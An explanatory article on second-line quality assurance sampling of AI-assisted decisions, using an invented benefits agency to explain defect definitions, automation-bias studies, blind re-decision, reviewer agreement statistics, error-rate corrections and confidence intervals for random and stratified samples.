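# Quality assurance sampling for AI-assisted decisions: risk-based, stratified, sentinel and post-incident samples

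## What is second-line quality assurance of AI-assisted decisions?

Second-line quality assurance means that a team checks finished decisions it had no part in making. The team draws a sample, checks whether each decision was right, and uses the results to estimate how often the organisation gets decisions wrong. The practice is older than AI. Medicare, the US public health insurer, estimates its improper payments from a sample of claims, and the UK Home Office reviews samples of asylum decisions. AI changes where the mistakes come from. In an AI-assisted decision, a model drafts or recommends the outcome and a person approves or changes it, so a wrong decision can start with either.

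### The path of one case

In an invented example, a person claiming a means-tested benefit sends in a form and bank statements. An AI system reads the file, recommends refusal because the statements show savings above the limit, and drafts the refusal letter. A caseworker sees the recommendation beside the evidence and can approve, change or reject it. The caseworker approves it, and the agency sends the letter. All of this is first-line work. The first line is the staff who handle cases and deal with the AI's output as they go.

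Three weeks later, the claim is included in the second line's monthly sample. A reviewer from a separate team, which handles no claims, re-examines the evidence and decides the claim afresh, ideally without seeing the AI's output or the first decision (a blind re-decision). The reviewer notices that the savings account belongs to the claimant's mother, so the claimant was entitled to the money. The refusal is a defect because it fails the agency's written standard for a correct decision. Establishing this reliably requires its own method.

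This defect is an escaped error, meaning the AI was wrong and the first line did not correct it. If the AI had correctly recommended payment and the caseworker had changed that to a refusal, the defect would be a wrongful override. An AI mistake that the caseworker corrects is not a defect, since the final decision is right. The AI's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of decisions, because it leaves out wrongful overrides and includes mistakes that caseworkers corrected.

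The caseworker and the reviewer read the same papers but do different jobs. The caseworker's approval is part of making the decision, and it happens on every case before the letter goes out, while other cases wait in the queue. The second-line reviewer checks a small share of cases afterwards. The agency can correct the wrong decisions that reviewers find, but a team that reviews a random 4% of decisions will find, on average, only 4% of the defects. This makes the check nearly useless as a filter, but it lets the agency estimate how common defects are in the other 96%.

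### The three lines model

The terms come from the three lines model, which divides responsibility for managing risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, first published it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". In the 2020 version, revised in 2024, the first line is the people who deliver an organisation's products or services. Second-line roles provide expertise, monitoring and challenge on the management of risk, and the IIA lists quality assurance among their possible objectives. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and answers to the governing body. For AI-assisted decisions, operations staff decide the cases, an oversight team measures how well they do it, and internal audit checks whether those measurements are reliable. An auditor might check whether the oversight team reviewed the cases it drew or replaced difficult cases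 with easier ones.

According to the IIA's paper, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. The head of quality and the head of operations may well report to the same director, who has an interest in a low defect rate. Under the paper's model, one team, or even one person, can also hold both first-line and second-line roles. For sampling, separating the two roles is worth the extra effort, because reviewers who also handle cases would end up grading their own decisions or those of close colleagues.

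A new statement replaced the paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that it keeps the core structure and that the second line's work may include monitoring and targeted reviews. The governance writer Norman Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the new text gives no examples of second-line functions and defines the second line so broadly that it is hard to tell who falls outside it. His complaint about the model is fair, but it makes little difference to sampling, which needs reviewers who handle no cases and can report a bad result without asking operations first.

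### Why approval by a person is not enough

A second team's review is useful even when a person has already approved every decision, because people approve wrong outputs and are bad at noticing when a system has got worse.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment, published in npj Digital Medicine as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, in which 48 physicians classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. Each physician then classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers had set the AI's recommendations in advance so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before they answered.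 The other half had to answer first and could then revise their answer, a technique known as cognitive forcing, which is meant to keep people thinking for themselves.

The physicians' accuracy fell along with the AI's, from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. The second group's answers before seeing the AI showed no significant decline over the four blocks, so worsening hearing does not explain the fall. From the second block onwards, the physicians did worse with the AI than that group did without it. The last block gives the cleanest measure of escaped errors because every recommendation in it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override, and the physicians accepted about 42% of the AI's errors in that block.

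In the first block, by contrast, the physicians made the results less accurate. Approving every AI recommendation would have scored 90%. The physicians scored about 81%, so in at least 8 of every 100 answers they must have replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong classification. A check that looked only for AI mistakes would miss these wrongful overrides.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable, rising to 18 when they were asked directly about changes in the system. Cognitive forcing, which required physicians to answer before seeing the AI's answer, did not help either. In the last block, that group scored 52.08%, against 64.58% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine. The group that answered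 first became less confident in its unassisted answers, even though they were as good as before.

These findings apply only partly to a benefits office. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, and all 48 worked in a quiet room on one isolated task, with no patient and no other clinical information. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so it is impossible to tell how much of the final drop came from the bad advice and how much from the mismatch. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, always in the same order, and few offices will meet such a steep decline. Schlicker and colleagues plausibly expect subtler faults, fatigue and time pressure to make the job harder still, but they did not test this.

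Other experiments had similar results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 participants, physicians who received error-free advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. All of them had been trained in AI, so training alone does not stop people from being misled by flawed advice. Seniority does not prevent this either. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The size of the effect varies considerably between studies, and all three are medical,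 so an organisation that wants to know how many errors its own approvers let through will have to measure it.

The second line will also have to measure error rates separately from the approver, who sees too few errors to notice a change. Suppose a caseworker handles 20 claims a day and the AI's error rate rises from 1% to 3%. Hardly anyone would notice the one extra wrong recommendation every two or three days. But if the first line let all the wrong recommendations through, a random sample of 400 decisions would turn up about 12 defects instead of about 4. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track shifts over many cases, may be better placed than a busy clinician to spot a malfunction.

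### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires oversight and monitoring but does not specify how much. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override it and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign competent overseers, monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months. *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data over the system's lifetime. None of the three articles sets a sample size or mentions a second line. They specify a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match. An amendment moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the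 Act lists as high-risk (FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), such as employment, education and credit assessment (*National Law Review*). Even then, compliance will be hard to demonstrate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective human oversight as a key example of a duty that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

### A caseload and the vocabulary of sampling

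These articles don't give a number, so an organisation has to work out its own. Suppose the invented benefits agency makes 10,000 AI-assisted decisions a month, and its second line has the staff to review 400 of them. The agency sorts its decisions into three groups, or strata, by risk.

| Stratum | Decisions a month | Defect rate | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| Medium risk | 1,500 | 4% | 60 |
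| High risk | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| All decisions | 10,000 | 2.0% | 200 |

The agency knows only the first two columns and is trying to find out the defect rates. Because the caseload is invented, anyone can compare a sample's estimates with the true rates. The low-risk stratum has the most defects of the three because it is so large. High-risk decisions make up 5% of the caseload and 30% of the defects, so reviewing only those decisions would miss the other 70%.

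The sampling frame is the list of decisions from which the team draws its sample. Here it should include all 10,000 decisions. If the export from the case system leaves out, for example, every claim that a caseworker later reopened, the team cannot learn anything about those claims from a sample of that list, however large.

The inclusion probability is the chance that a given decision ends up in the sample. If the team draws 400 decisions purely at random from the month's full list of 10,000, each has a 4% chance of being selected. The sampling weight is one divided by that probability, or 25, so each reviewed decision represents 25 decisions in the caseload. If the reviewers find 8 defects, the estimate for the month is 8 × 25 = 200 defects, or 2.0% of decisions.

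Weights matter when decisions have unequal chances of being selected for review. Suppose the team reviews 100 of the 500 high-risk decisions. The inclusion probability in that stratum is 20% and the weight is 5, so each defect found there represents 5 decisions rather than 25. If the team ignores the weights and divides the number of defects by the number of reviews, it will report the defect rate for its sample rather than its caseload.

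Eight defects in 400 reviews was the expected result, but chance could easily have produced 5 or 12. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this chance variation. For 8 defects in 400 random reviews, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to about 3.9%, or 90 to 390 defects a month. The "95%" means that if the team repeatedly drew fresh samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval allows only for chance in which cases are sampled. If reviewers misjudge cases or the sampling frame is missing cases, these errors may shift the interval away from the true rate without making it wider.

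The team can divide the 400 reviews among four kinds of sample. For a stratified sample, the team divides the caseload into groups, such as the three strata in the table, and draws a random sample from each. For a risk-based sample, it selects decisions at a higher rate if it thinks they are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if wrong. A sentinel case is one that the team chooses or plants to give early warning, such as a claim with a known answer placed in the ordinary queue. A surge sample is a temporary extra sample that the team draws after an incident from past decisions (a look-back), new ones, or both.

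## What counts as a defect, and how do reviewers establish one?

The 2.0% defect rate in the invented caseload is meaningful only if someone can tell a wrong decision from a right one. Two competent reviewers can disagree about the same file because one has made a mistake or because nobody has told them which faults count as defects.

### Three kinds of fault

The plainest defect is a wrong outcome, where the agency refuses a claimant who qualifies or pays one who does not. A decision can also reach the right outcome for reasons the file does not support. Suppose the claimant whose mother's savings the AI counted also earns too much to qualify. The refusal is right, but the letter gives her a false reason. Staff can also break a procedural rule without affecting the outcome or the reasons, for instance by sending the letter a week late.

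US disability reviewers use similar categories. The Social Security Administration's *Deficiency Citation and Support* (2026) defines a deficiency as a failure to follow agency policy in a disability determination, and grades it by its actual or potential effect on the result. It distinguishes "decisional" deficiencies, which are wrong determinations on fully documented files, from "documentation" deficiencies. Other guidance from the Social Security Administration (2026) has a separate class for procedural lapses that do not affect the basic decision or the period of disability.

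The invented agency counts only wrong outcomes as defects and reports the other two faults as separate rates. If it added all three together, a month of late letters could look as bad as a month of wrongful refusals.

Reviewers should count unsupported reasons as defects even when the decision is correct, because the same mistake may change the outcome of the next case. In a medical study, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital admissions to AI systems in stages, releasing only the evidence available at each stage, and asked people with clinical backgrounds to rate the systems' decisions. A check of the final diagnosis alone would have passed every run that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, but in the cases from a Chinese cardiology department, 55.2% of those runs included at least one decision rated as having moderate or severe potential for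 harm.

Reviewers should judge a decision on the evidence available and the rules in force when the caseworker made it. If the only proof that the savings belonged to the mother arrived a month after the refusal, the agency should look at the claim again, but the refusal was not a defect unless the caseworker ought to have asked for that proof. Chen and colleagues faced this problem because their raters had each patient's final diagnosis. An AI model rated every decision, and they told it not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it, and to accept any clinically defensible alternative.

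Accepting alternative decisions matters wherever the rules leave room for judgement. Under Social Security Administration (2020) guidance on "substitution of judgment", reviewers may not cite a decisional deficiency merely because they would have decided differently, as long as the determination complied with policy.

### Severity

Chen and colleagues score each decision twice, from 0 to 2 for clinical validity and from 0 to 3 for potential harm. A decision can be poor on one measure and acceptable on the other. An unjustified test may be unacceptable but do no real harm, while a defensible treatment may still be risky. In a benefits office, an award that is a few pounds too low is plainly wrong but does little harm. The harm score reflects what could foreseeably follow, whether or not it did, so a wrongful refusal to a tenant in arrears is severe even if a relative pays the rent.

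Reviewers find it much harder to agree on severity than on correctness. Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their raters on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on validity and 0.23 on harm. In a pilot, ten raters who judged the same 50 errors had an agreement of 0.16 on whether an error carried moderate or severe potential harm. An agency should expect similar disagreement, and should not draw strong conclusions from a small change in its count of severe defects.

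A high rate of disagreement does not imply a high rate of harm. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* describes abdominal CT scans on which a second reading differed from the first in 17% of cases but changed treatment in only 3%. Similarly, the rate at which physicians disagreed with an AI in Utah, which a later section examines, may not reflect the rate of harm.

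### Escaped errors and wrongful overrides

Once a reviewer has settled whether the final decision was right, the AI's original output shows where any defect came from. In the invented caseload, the month's 10,000 decisions divide like this:

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 9,160 | 40 (wrongful overrides) | 9,200 |
| AI wrong | 640 (corrected by the first line) | 160 (escaped errors) | 800 |
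| All | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The AI is wrong in 8% of cases, but the defect rate is a quarter of that because the first line corrects 80% of the AI's errors. Real first lines may do worse. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations, or 58%, reached the final clinical records. If a caseworker replaces the AI's wrong award with a different wrong award, the agency counts this as an escaped error because the first line failed to correct the AI.

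The split matters because escaped errors and wrongful overrides have different remedies. A better model or more careful approval would reduce escaped errors, whereas better training for caseworkers or a clearer display of the evidence behind the AI's answer would reduce wrongful overrides. To fill in the table, the agency has to store the AI's output as it was before the caseworker reviewed it. Small samples will also leave the wrongful-override cell nearly empty. On average, a random sample of 400 contains about six escaped errors and fewer than two wrongful overrides. Roughly one month in five, the sample will contain no wrongful overrides, so the agency would have to pool several months before drawing any conclusions about them.

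It also helps to record when each mistake was found. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose this for AI companies that use AI in their own research. A company would randomly sample pieces of AI-generated work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and log what kind of human review each received, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found and how severe they were. It would also log whether each defect was found during review, between review and use, or after the work went into use. (They use "defect" more broadly than it is used here, to include mistakes that review catches.) In the benefits agency, the 640 corrected errors would count as found during review, while a wrongful refusal discovered only through an appeal would count as found after use.

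Chan and colleagues have a proposal but no results yet, and they rate its feasibility as low to moderate, partly because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in work such as a scientific paper. They also warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones, in which case a low count of defects found late could mean that nobody knew what to look for.

### Blind re-decision or open check?

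The alternative to a blind re-decision is an open check, in which the reviewer reads the whole file, including the AI's draft and the caseworker's decision, and looks for mistakes.

Reviewers usually work faster in open checks, where they can see the model's answer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of text classification, two annotators first checked a model's labels on 40 short texts and then worked without seeing its answers. The blind work took about 50% longer and agreement fell only slightly, so the researchers used open checking for the next 160 texts. But in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators, seeing a model's suggestions did not make people any faster.

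The annotators took up the suggestions so readily that the model looked far more accurate when scored against their labels. For some labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher than when it was scored against the work of unaided people. These tasks were subjective, and a savings limit leaves less room for suggestion. But if second-line reviewers drift towards the AI's answer, they will also overstate its accuracy.

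Trained experts also drift toward an opinion they have seen, though less. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms two readers examined in turn. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's opinion from the second. When the first reader had recalled a woman for further tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded and 33.0% if not. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing that opinion made almost no difference. Disagreements went to arbitration, so when anchoring suppressed a disagreement, the case never got a third opinion. The study was observational, and first readers also recalled fewer women in the blinded group, so the two groups differed in other ways. Cancer detection was similar in both.

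Suppose an open check takes 40 minutes and a blind re-decision takes an hour. In 400 hours, reviewers could complete 400 blind re-decisions or 600 open checks. At a true defect rate of 2.0%, the 600 files would contain about 12 defects. If anchored reviewers accept half of them, the agency will report 1.0%, half the true rate, with a narrower interval than the blind re-decisions would have given.

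Blind re-decision also has gaps. A reviewer who never sees the letter cannot notice that its reasons are false or that it was sent late. A reviewer who works from a case summary written by the AI is not really blind, and needs the original papers. A blind reviewer can also misread a rule in the same way as the caseworker, so that both reach the same wrong answer. Some differences between the reviewer and the caseworker will be legitimate differences of judgement, which is why the Social Security Administration warns its reviewers against "de novo" review, meaning deciding the case again from scratch.

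The agency can get most of the benefit of both methods by using them in sequence. The reviewer first decides the case blind, and the system locks that answer. The reviewer then opens the full file and checks the reasons, the procedure, and whether the original decision met the written standard. If the blind answer differs from the original decision, the reviewer has reason to look more closely, but records a defect only if the original decision fails the standard.

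### Adjudication and cases nobody can settle

When the reviewer and the first line disagree, a third person can decide the case, preferably without knowing who gave which answer. Radiology studies often do this. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, two radiology readers examined each image without seeing each other's findings or the AI's, and a third radiologist decided the 4.74% of cases on which they differed.

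Sending only disagreements to the third person misses cases where the first two agree but are both wrong. Chen and colleagues had three raters score every decision in their sample. The median score stood unless the raters were far apart or one of them formally disputed a critical action. Decisions that met either condition, 23.0% of the total, went to a senior physician. Chen and colleagues also sent the senior physician a random 10% of the rest to check for shared errors. In that random sample, the senior physician's score moved 2.0% of decisions across the threshold for "unacceptable" or "potentially unsafe".

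The 2.0% is weak reassurance because it represents only about two decisions. The raters scored 1,372 decisions, and the random recheck covered about 106 of them. With a sample that small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The senior physicians could also see the three raters' scores and reasons, which may have influenced their judgment. The recheck is still worth copying, with the earlier scores hidden.

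Some cases stay unsettled even then, because a document is missing or the rule is unclear. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe how a food-delivery business handles such cases when it inspects its AI customer-service agent. An outside AI model screens conversations, analyses the suspicious ones and then reviews the analysis separately, with the name of the model that produced the conversation withheld. It labels each case bad, expected or inconclusive under the policy in force at the time. The business divides the number of confirmed bad cases by the number of all conversations in the period, including inconclusive ones and those the screening never sent for close analysis. Jiang and colleagues point out that the result is only a lower bound on the true rate, provided that the confirmed cases really are bad.

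They also used the procedure to compare versions of the agent on simulated conversations, where the bad-case rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of retraining. A fall that large is probably real improvement, but a lower bound can also fall because more cases go unconfirmed. A business that quotes a lower bound should therefore report its inconclusive cases too.

If the benefits agency's 400 reviews produce 8 confirmed defects and 6 inconclusive cases, the defect rate in the sample lies between 2.0% (8/400) and 3.5% (14/400). Dropping the six inconclusive cases would give 2.03% (8/394), but that assumes unclear files contain defects no more often than clear ones.

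### Why kappa behaves oddly when defects are rare

An agency can test how consistent its reviewers are by giving two of them the same files. Raw agreement flatters them, because two reviewers who passed every file unread would agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

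It is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Take two reviewers who each have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that they catch 80% of defects, and a specificity of 98%, meaning that they pass 98% of correct decisions. Suppose they make their mistakes independently. If both reviewed the whole caseload, the expected result would be:

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B passes |
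|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 132 | 224 |
| Reviewer A passes | 224 | 9,420 |

The two reviewers agree on 95.5% of decisions. But each flags only 3.56% of files, so chance alone would produce 93.1% agreement, and kappa is 0.024/0.069, or 0.35. If the same reviewers checked a set of files in which half the decisions were defects, raw agreement would drop to 82%, but kappa would rise to 0.63. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) quotes a rule of thumb under which values above 0.6 show high agreement and values below 0.4 show discordance. By that rule, the reviewers are discordant on the first set of files and in high agreement on the second, even though they judge files the same way in both.

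Kappa can even be negative. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters agreed on 90.4% of items, yet kappa was −0.011. The paper attributes this to the paradox, since each rater had accepted 95.0% of the items. But the same figures imply that both raters rejected the same item only about 0.2% of the time, which is what chance would produce. The low kappa was therefore accurate, because the raters showed no sign of agreeing on which items were bad.

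Gwet's AC1, which Zec and colleagues recommend instead, is a poor choice for defect reviews because it stays high when one answer dominates. The two reviewers in the table would score 0.95, but two people who each flagged 3.56% of files at random, without opening them, would score 0.93. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that AC1 can be positive even when raters answer independently of the evidence, and advises checking agreement on positives and on negatives separately. Here, when one reviewer flags a file, the other also flags it 37% of the time, and when one passes a file, the other passes it 98% of the time. A manager can learn more from those two figures than from either coefficient, and the flagged files behind the 37% figure are worth bringing to a calibration session, which a later section covers.

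### Correcting the rate for reviewer error

Reviewers' mistakes distort the defect rate as well as the agreement figures. With 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, reviewers would flag 160 of the caseload's 200 defects and 196 (2%) of its 9,800 correct decisions. These 356 flags would make a true defect rate of 2.0% appear as 3.56%, and more than half of the flagged decisions would be correct. This happens even with a false-alarm rate of 2% because there are 49 correct decisions for every defect.

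If the agency knows how often its reviewers err, it can work backwards. Write t for the true rate, a for the apparent rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. The apparent rate is the defects caught plus the false alarms:

a = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in the same way:

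t = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here that is (0.0356 − 0.02) / 0.78, or 2.0%.

The correction fails when Se + Sp equals 1, because reviewers are then as likely to flag a correct decision as a defective one, and their flags carry no information. Close to that point, the estimate becomes unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Most second lines will be well above it. When defects are rare, the more likely problem is the numerator, which subtracts a false-alarm rate from an apparent rate that is not much larger. If the agency put specificity at 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate for the same 3.56% would be 0.7%. At 96%, it would be negative.

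Chance in the sample can also push the corrected rate below zero. In a sample of 400, this happens whenever reviewers flag fewer than 8 files, which would occur about one month in 40 even with the right values for Se and Sp. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. That is reasonable as arithmetic, but a manager who sees "0%" may not realise that it means "too few flags to tell".

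The agency must usually estimate sensitivity and specificity from files whose correct answers it has established separately, which adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues describe a rapid HIV test on which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because specificity was estimated from 32 people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity on one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

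With 400 reviews, the benefits agency's standard error would be 0.7 points if its reviewers were perfect. With these reviewers, it would be 1.2 points if the agency knew their error rates exactly, and 1.7 points if it had estimated specificity from 200 correct decisions and sensitivity from 50 defects. Nearly all of the increase from 1.2 to 1.7 points would come from uncertainty about specificity.

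An alternative that takes less work is to send every flagged file to an adjudicator, about 14 files in a sample of 400. If the adjudicator is reliable, this removes the false alarms, so specificity is effectively 100% and the only correction needed is to divide the apparent defect rate by sensitivity. About 6 confirmed defects remain, an apparent rate of 1.6%, and dividing by a sensitivity of 0.8 gives an estimated defect rate of 2.0%.

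The agency still needs to know its reviewers' sensitivity. Without it, the 1.6% is a lower bound, like the food-delivery firm's figure. The agency could recheck the files that reviewers passed, but a month's 386 passed files contain fewer than two missed defects on average, so it would have to pool rechecks over a long period or plant files whose correct answer it already knows.

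## How do random and stratified samples measure the defect rate?

In the earlier example, a random sample of 400 decisions had 8 defects, so the estimated defect rate is 2.0%. We assume for now that the reviewers judge every file correctly, so the only uncertainty comes from which 400 decisions happened to be in the sample.

### An interval for 8 defects in 400

The standard error is roughly how far an estimate tends to fall from the true rate by chance. For a random sample, it is

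standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the defect rate and n is the number of reviews. Here it comes to 0.70 percentage points. The interval in most textbooks, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.6% to 3.4%.

The Wald interval works badly when defects are rare. At a true rate of 2.0%, it contains that rate in only 89.5% of samples of 400, and most of the misses understate the defect rate. About one sample in ten has four defects or fewer, which puts the whole interval below 2.0%. A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that at a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval contains that rate in 94.5% of samples of 591 but only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of samples of 592 have exactly one defect, and at that size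 their interval ends just below 0.5%.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids most of this trouble. To build it, take each possible true rate in turn, work out the standard error at that rate, and keep the rate if the sample's 2.0% lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 8 defects in 400 reviews, the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 3.9%. When the true rate is 2.0%, intervals calculated this way contain it in 95.4% of samples of this size. The lower limit of 0.9% quoted earlier comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which guarantees at least 95% coverage and so gives a slightly wider interval. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simpler, though they find the two very similar.

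An interval from 1.0% to 3.9% is too wide for judging small changes from month to month. The difference between two monthly estimates has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so a rise from 8 defects to 12 could easily be chance. Combining a year of such samples, with 96 defects in 4,800 reviews, narrows the interval to between 1.6% and 2.4%, but it describes the year's average and would not reveal a bad month.

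### Why the number reviewed matters more than the percentage

The formula for the standard error includes the number of reviews but not the size of the caseload. In a sample of 400 decisions, the chance variation in the number of defects depends on the caseload's defect rate and hardly at all on how many decisions the agency leaves unreviewed.

Caseload size does matter when the sample takes in a large part of it. The finite-population correction allows for this by multiplying the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of decisions in the caseload. At a true defect rate of 2.0%, the corrected standard errors are:

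| Decisions a month | Share covered by 400 reviews | Standard error with 400 reviews | Reviews needed to cover 4% | Standard error with 4% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.54 points | 40 | 2.17 points |
| 10,000 | 4% | 0.69 points | 400 | 0.69 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.70 points | 4,000 | 0.22 points |

A policy of reviewing 4% of decisions therefore gives a small office too few reviews to estimate its defect rate well. With 40 reviews a month and a true rate of 2.0%, it would find no defects in about 45% of months. The large office may be reviewing more decisions than it needs for a sufficiently precise estimate.

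*Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025) gives a worked example from an audit of AI labels. An AI sorted 19,405 records of research papers, and a person who could not see the AI's labels checked 1,000 of the records. The margin of error was 3.02 points in the worst case, a true rate of 50%. Without the correction for having sampled 5% of the records, it would have been only slightly higher, at 3.10 points. A margin of 3.00 points would have required 1,012 records, or about 1,060 if there had been ten times as many papers.

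Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the benefits agency would have to review 1,600 decisions a month instead of 400 to halve its standard error.

### When reviewers find no defects

The true defect rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no defects. The Wald interval is useless in this case because it has zero width. A better approach is to find the highest defect rate at which a sample with no defects would not be too unlikely.

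If the defect rate is p, the chance that one random decision is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. (This ignores the finite-population correction, which makes the result slightly cautious.) Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The agency needs 299 reviews with no defects before it can say with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 1%. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many reviews.

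When p is small, the required sample is about 3/p and the upper 95% confidence bound after n clean reviews is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for samples of more than 30, as a reminder that an operation with no recorded complications may still have a complication rate above zero. After 400 clean reviews, the benefits agency could put its defect rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

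The formula requires a sample with no defects, which is demanding even for a good operation. If the true defect rate were 0.5%, half the 1% limit, only 22% of samples of 299 would have no defects. A later section covers pass-or-fail rules that allow a few defects.

When reviewers miss a defect, they count the decision as correct, which lowers the measured defect rate. With the 80% sensitivity assumed earlier, a true rate of 1% would be measured as 0.8%, and the number of clean reviews needed would rise from 299 to 373.

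### Combining the strata into one rate

To get one rate from a stratified sample, the agency estimates each stratum's defect rate and averages the rates according to the strata's shares of the caseload:

overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃

Here W is a stratum's share of all decisions (0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 in the invented caseload) and p is the defect rate among its reviewed decisions. Suppose the agency reviews 254 low-risk, 94 medium-risk and 52 high-risk decisions and finds 3, 4 and 6 defects. The overall estimate is 0.80 × 1.2% + 0.15 × 4.3% + 0.05 × 11.5%, or about 2.2%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 3.25% (13 defects in 400 reviews).

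The variance, which is the square of the standard error, adds up across the strata in a similar way:

variance = sum over strata of W² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

where n and N are now the numbers of reviews and decisions in that stratum. In the example, the standard error is 0.65 points. A random sample would need about 500 reviews to do as well, and putting that "effective" sample size into the Wilson formula gives an interval from 1.2% to 3.8%.

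Because each stratum's share is squared, a large stratum with few reviews can account for most of the uncertainty. This happened to Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, who studied text-to-SQL systems, which turn plain-language questions into database queries. Their benchmark has 508 questions, each with a reference query that serves as the right answer, and they wanted to know how many of the reference queries were themselves faulty. An AI reviewer had flagged 73 as suspect and examined another 130 without flagging them. Nobody had examined the other 305, because the benchmark's automatic test had never rejected an answer to those questions. Two database experts, who could not see which group a question belonged to, then checked a sample:

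| Group | Questions | Checked | Faulty | Estimated faulty in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 73 | 40 | 40 |
| Examined, not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 | 26 |
| Never examined | 305 | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| All | 508 | 153 | 51 | 89 |

The weighted estimate is 89 of 508, or 17.5%, with an interval from 12.2% to 22.8%. The unweighted figure is 51 of 153, or 33%. Checking only the flagged questions would have found 40 faulty queries, fewer than half the estimated total. The researchers preregistered the experts' check but not the weighted estimate.

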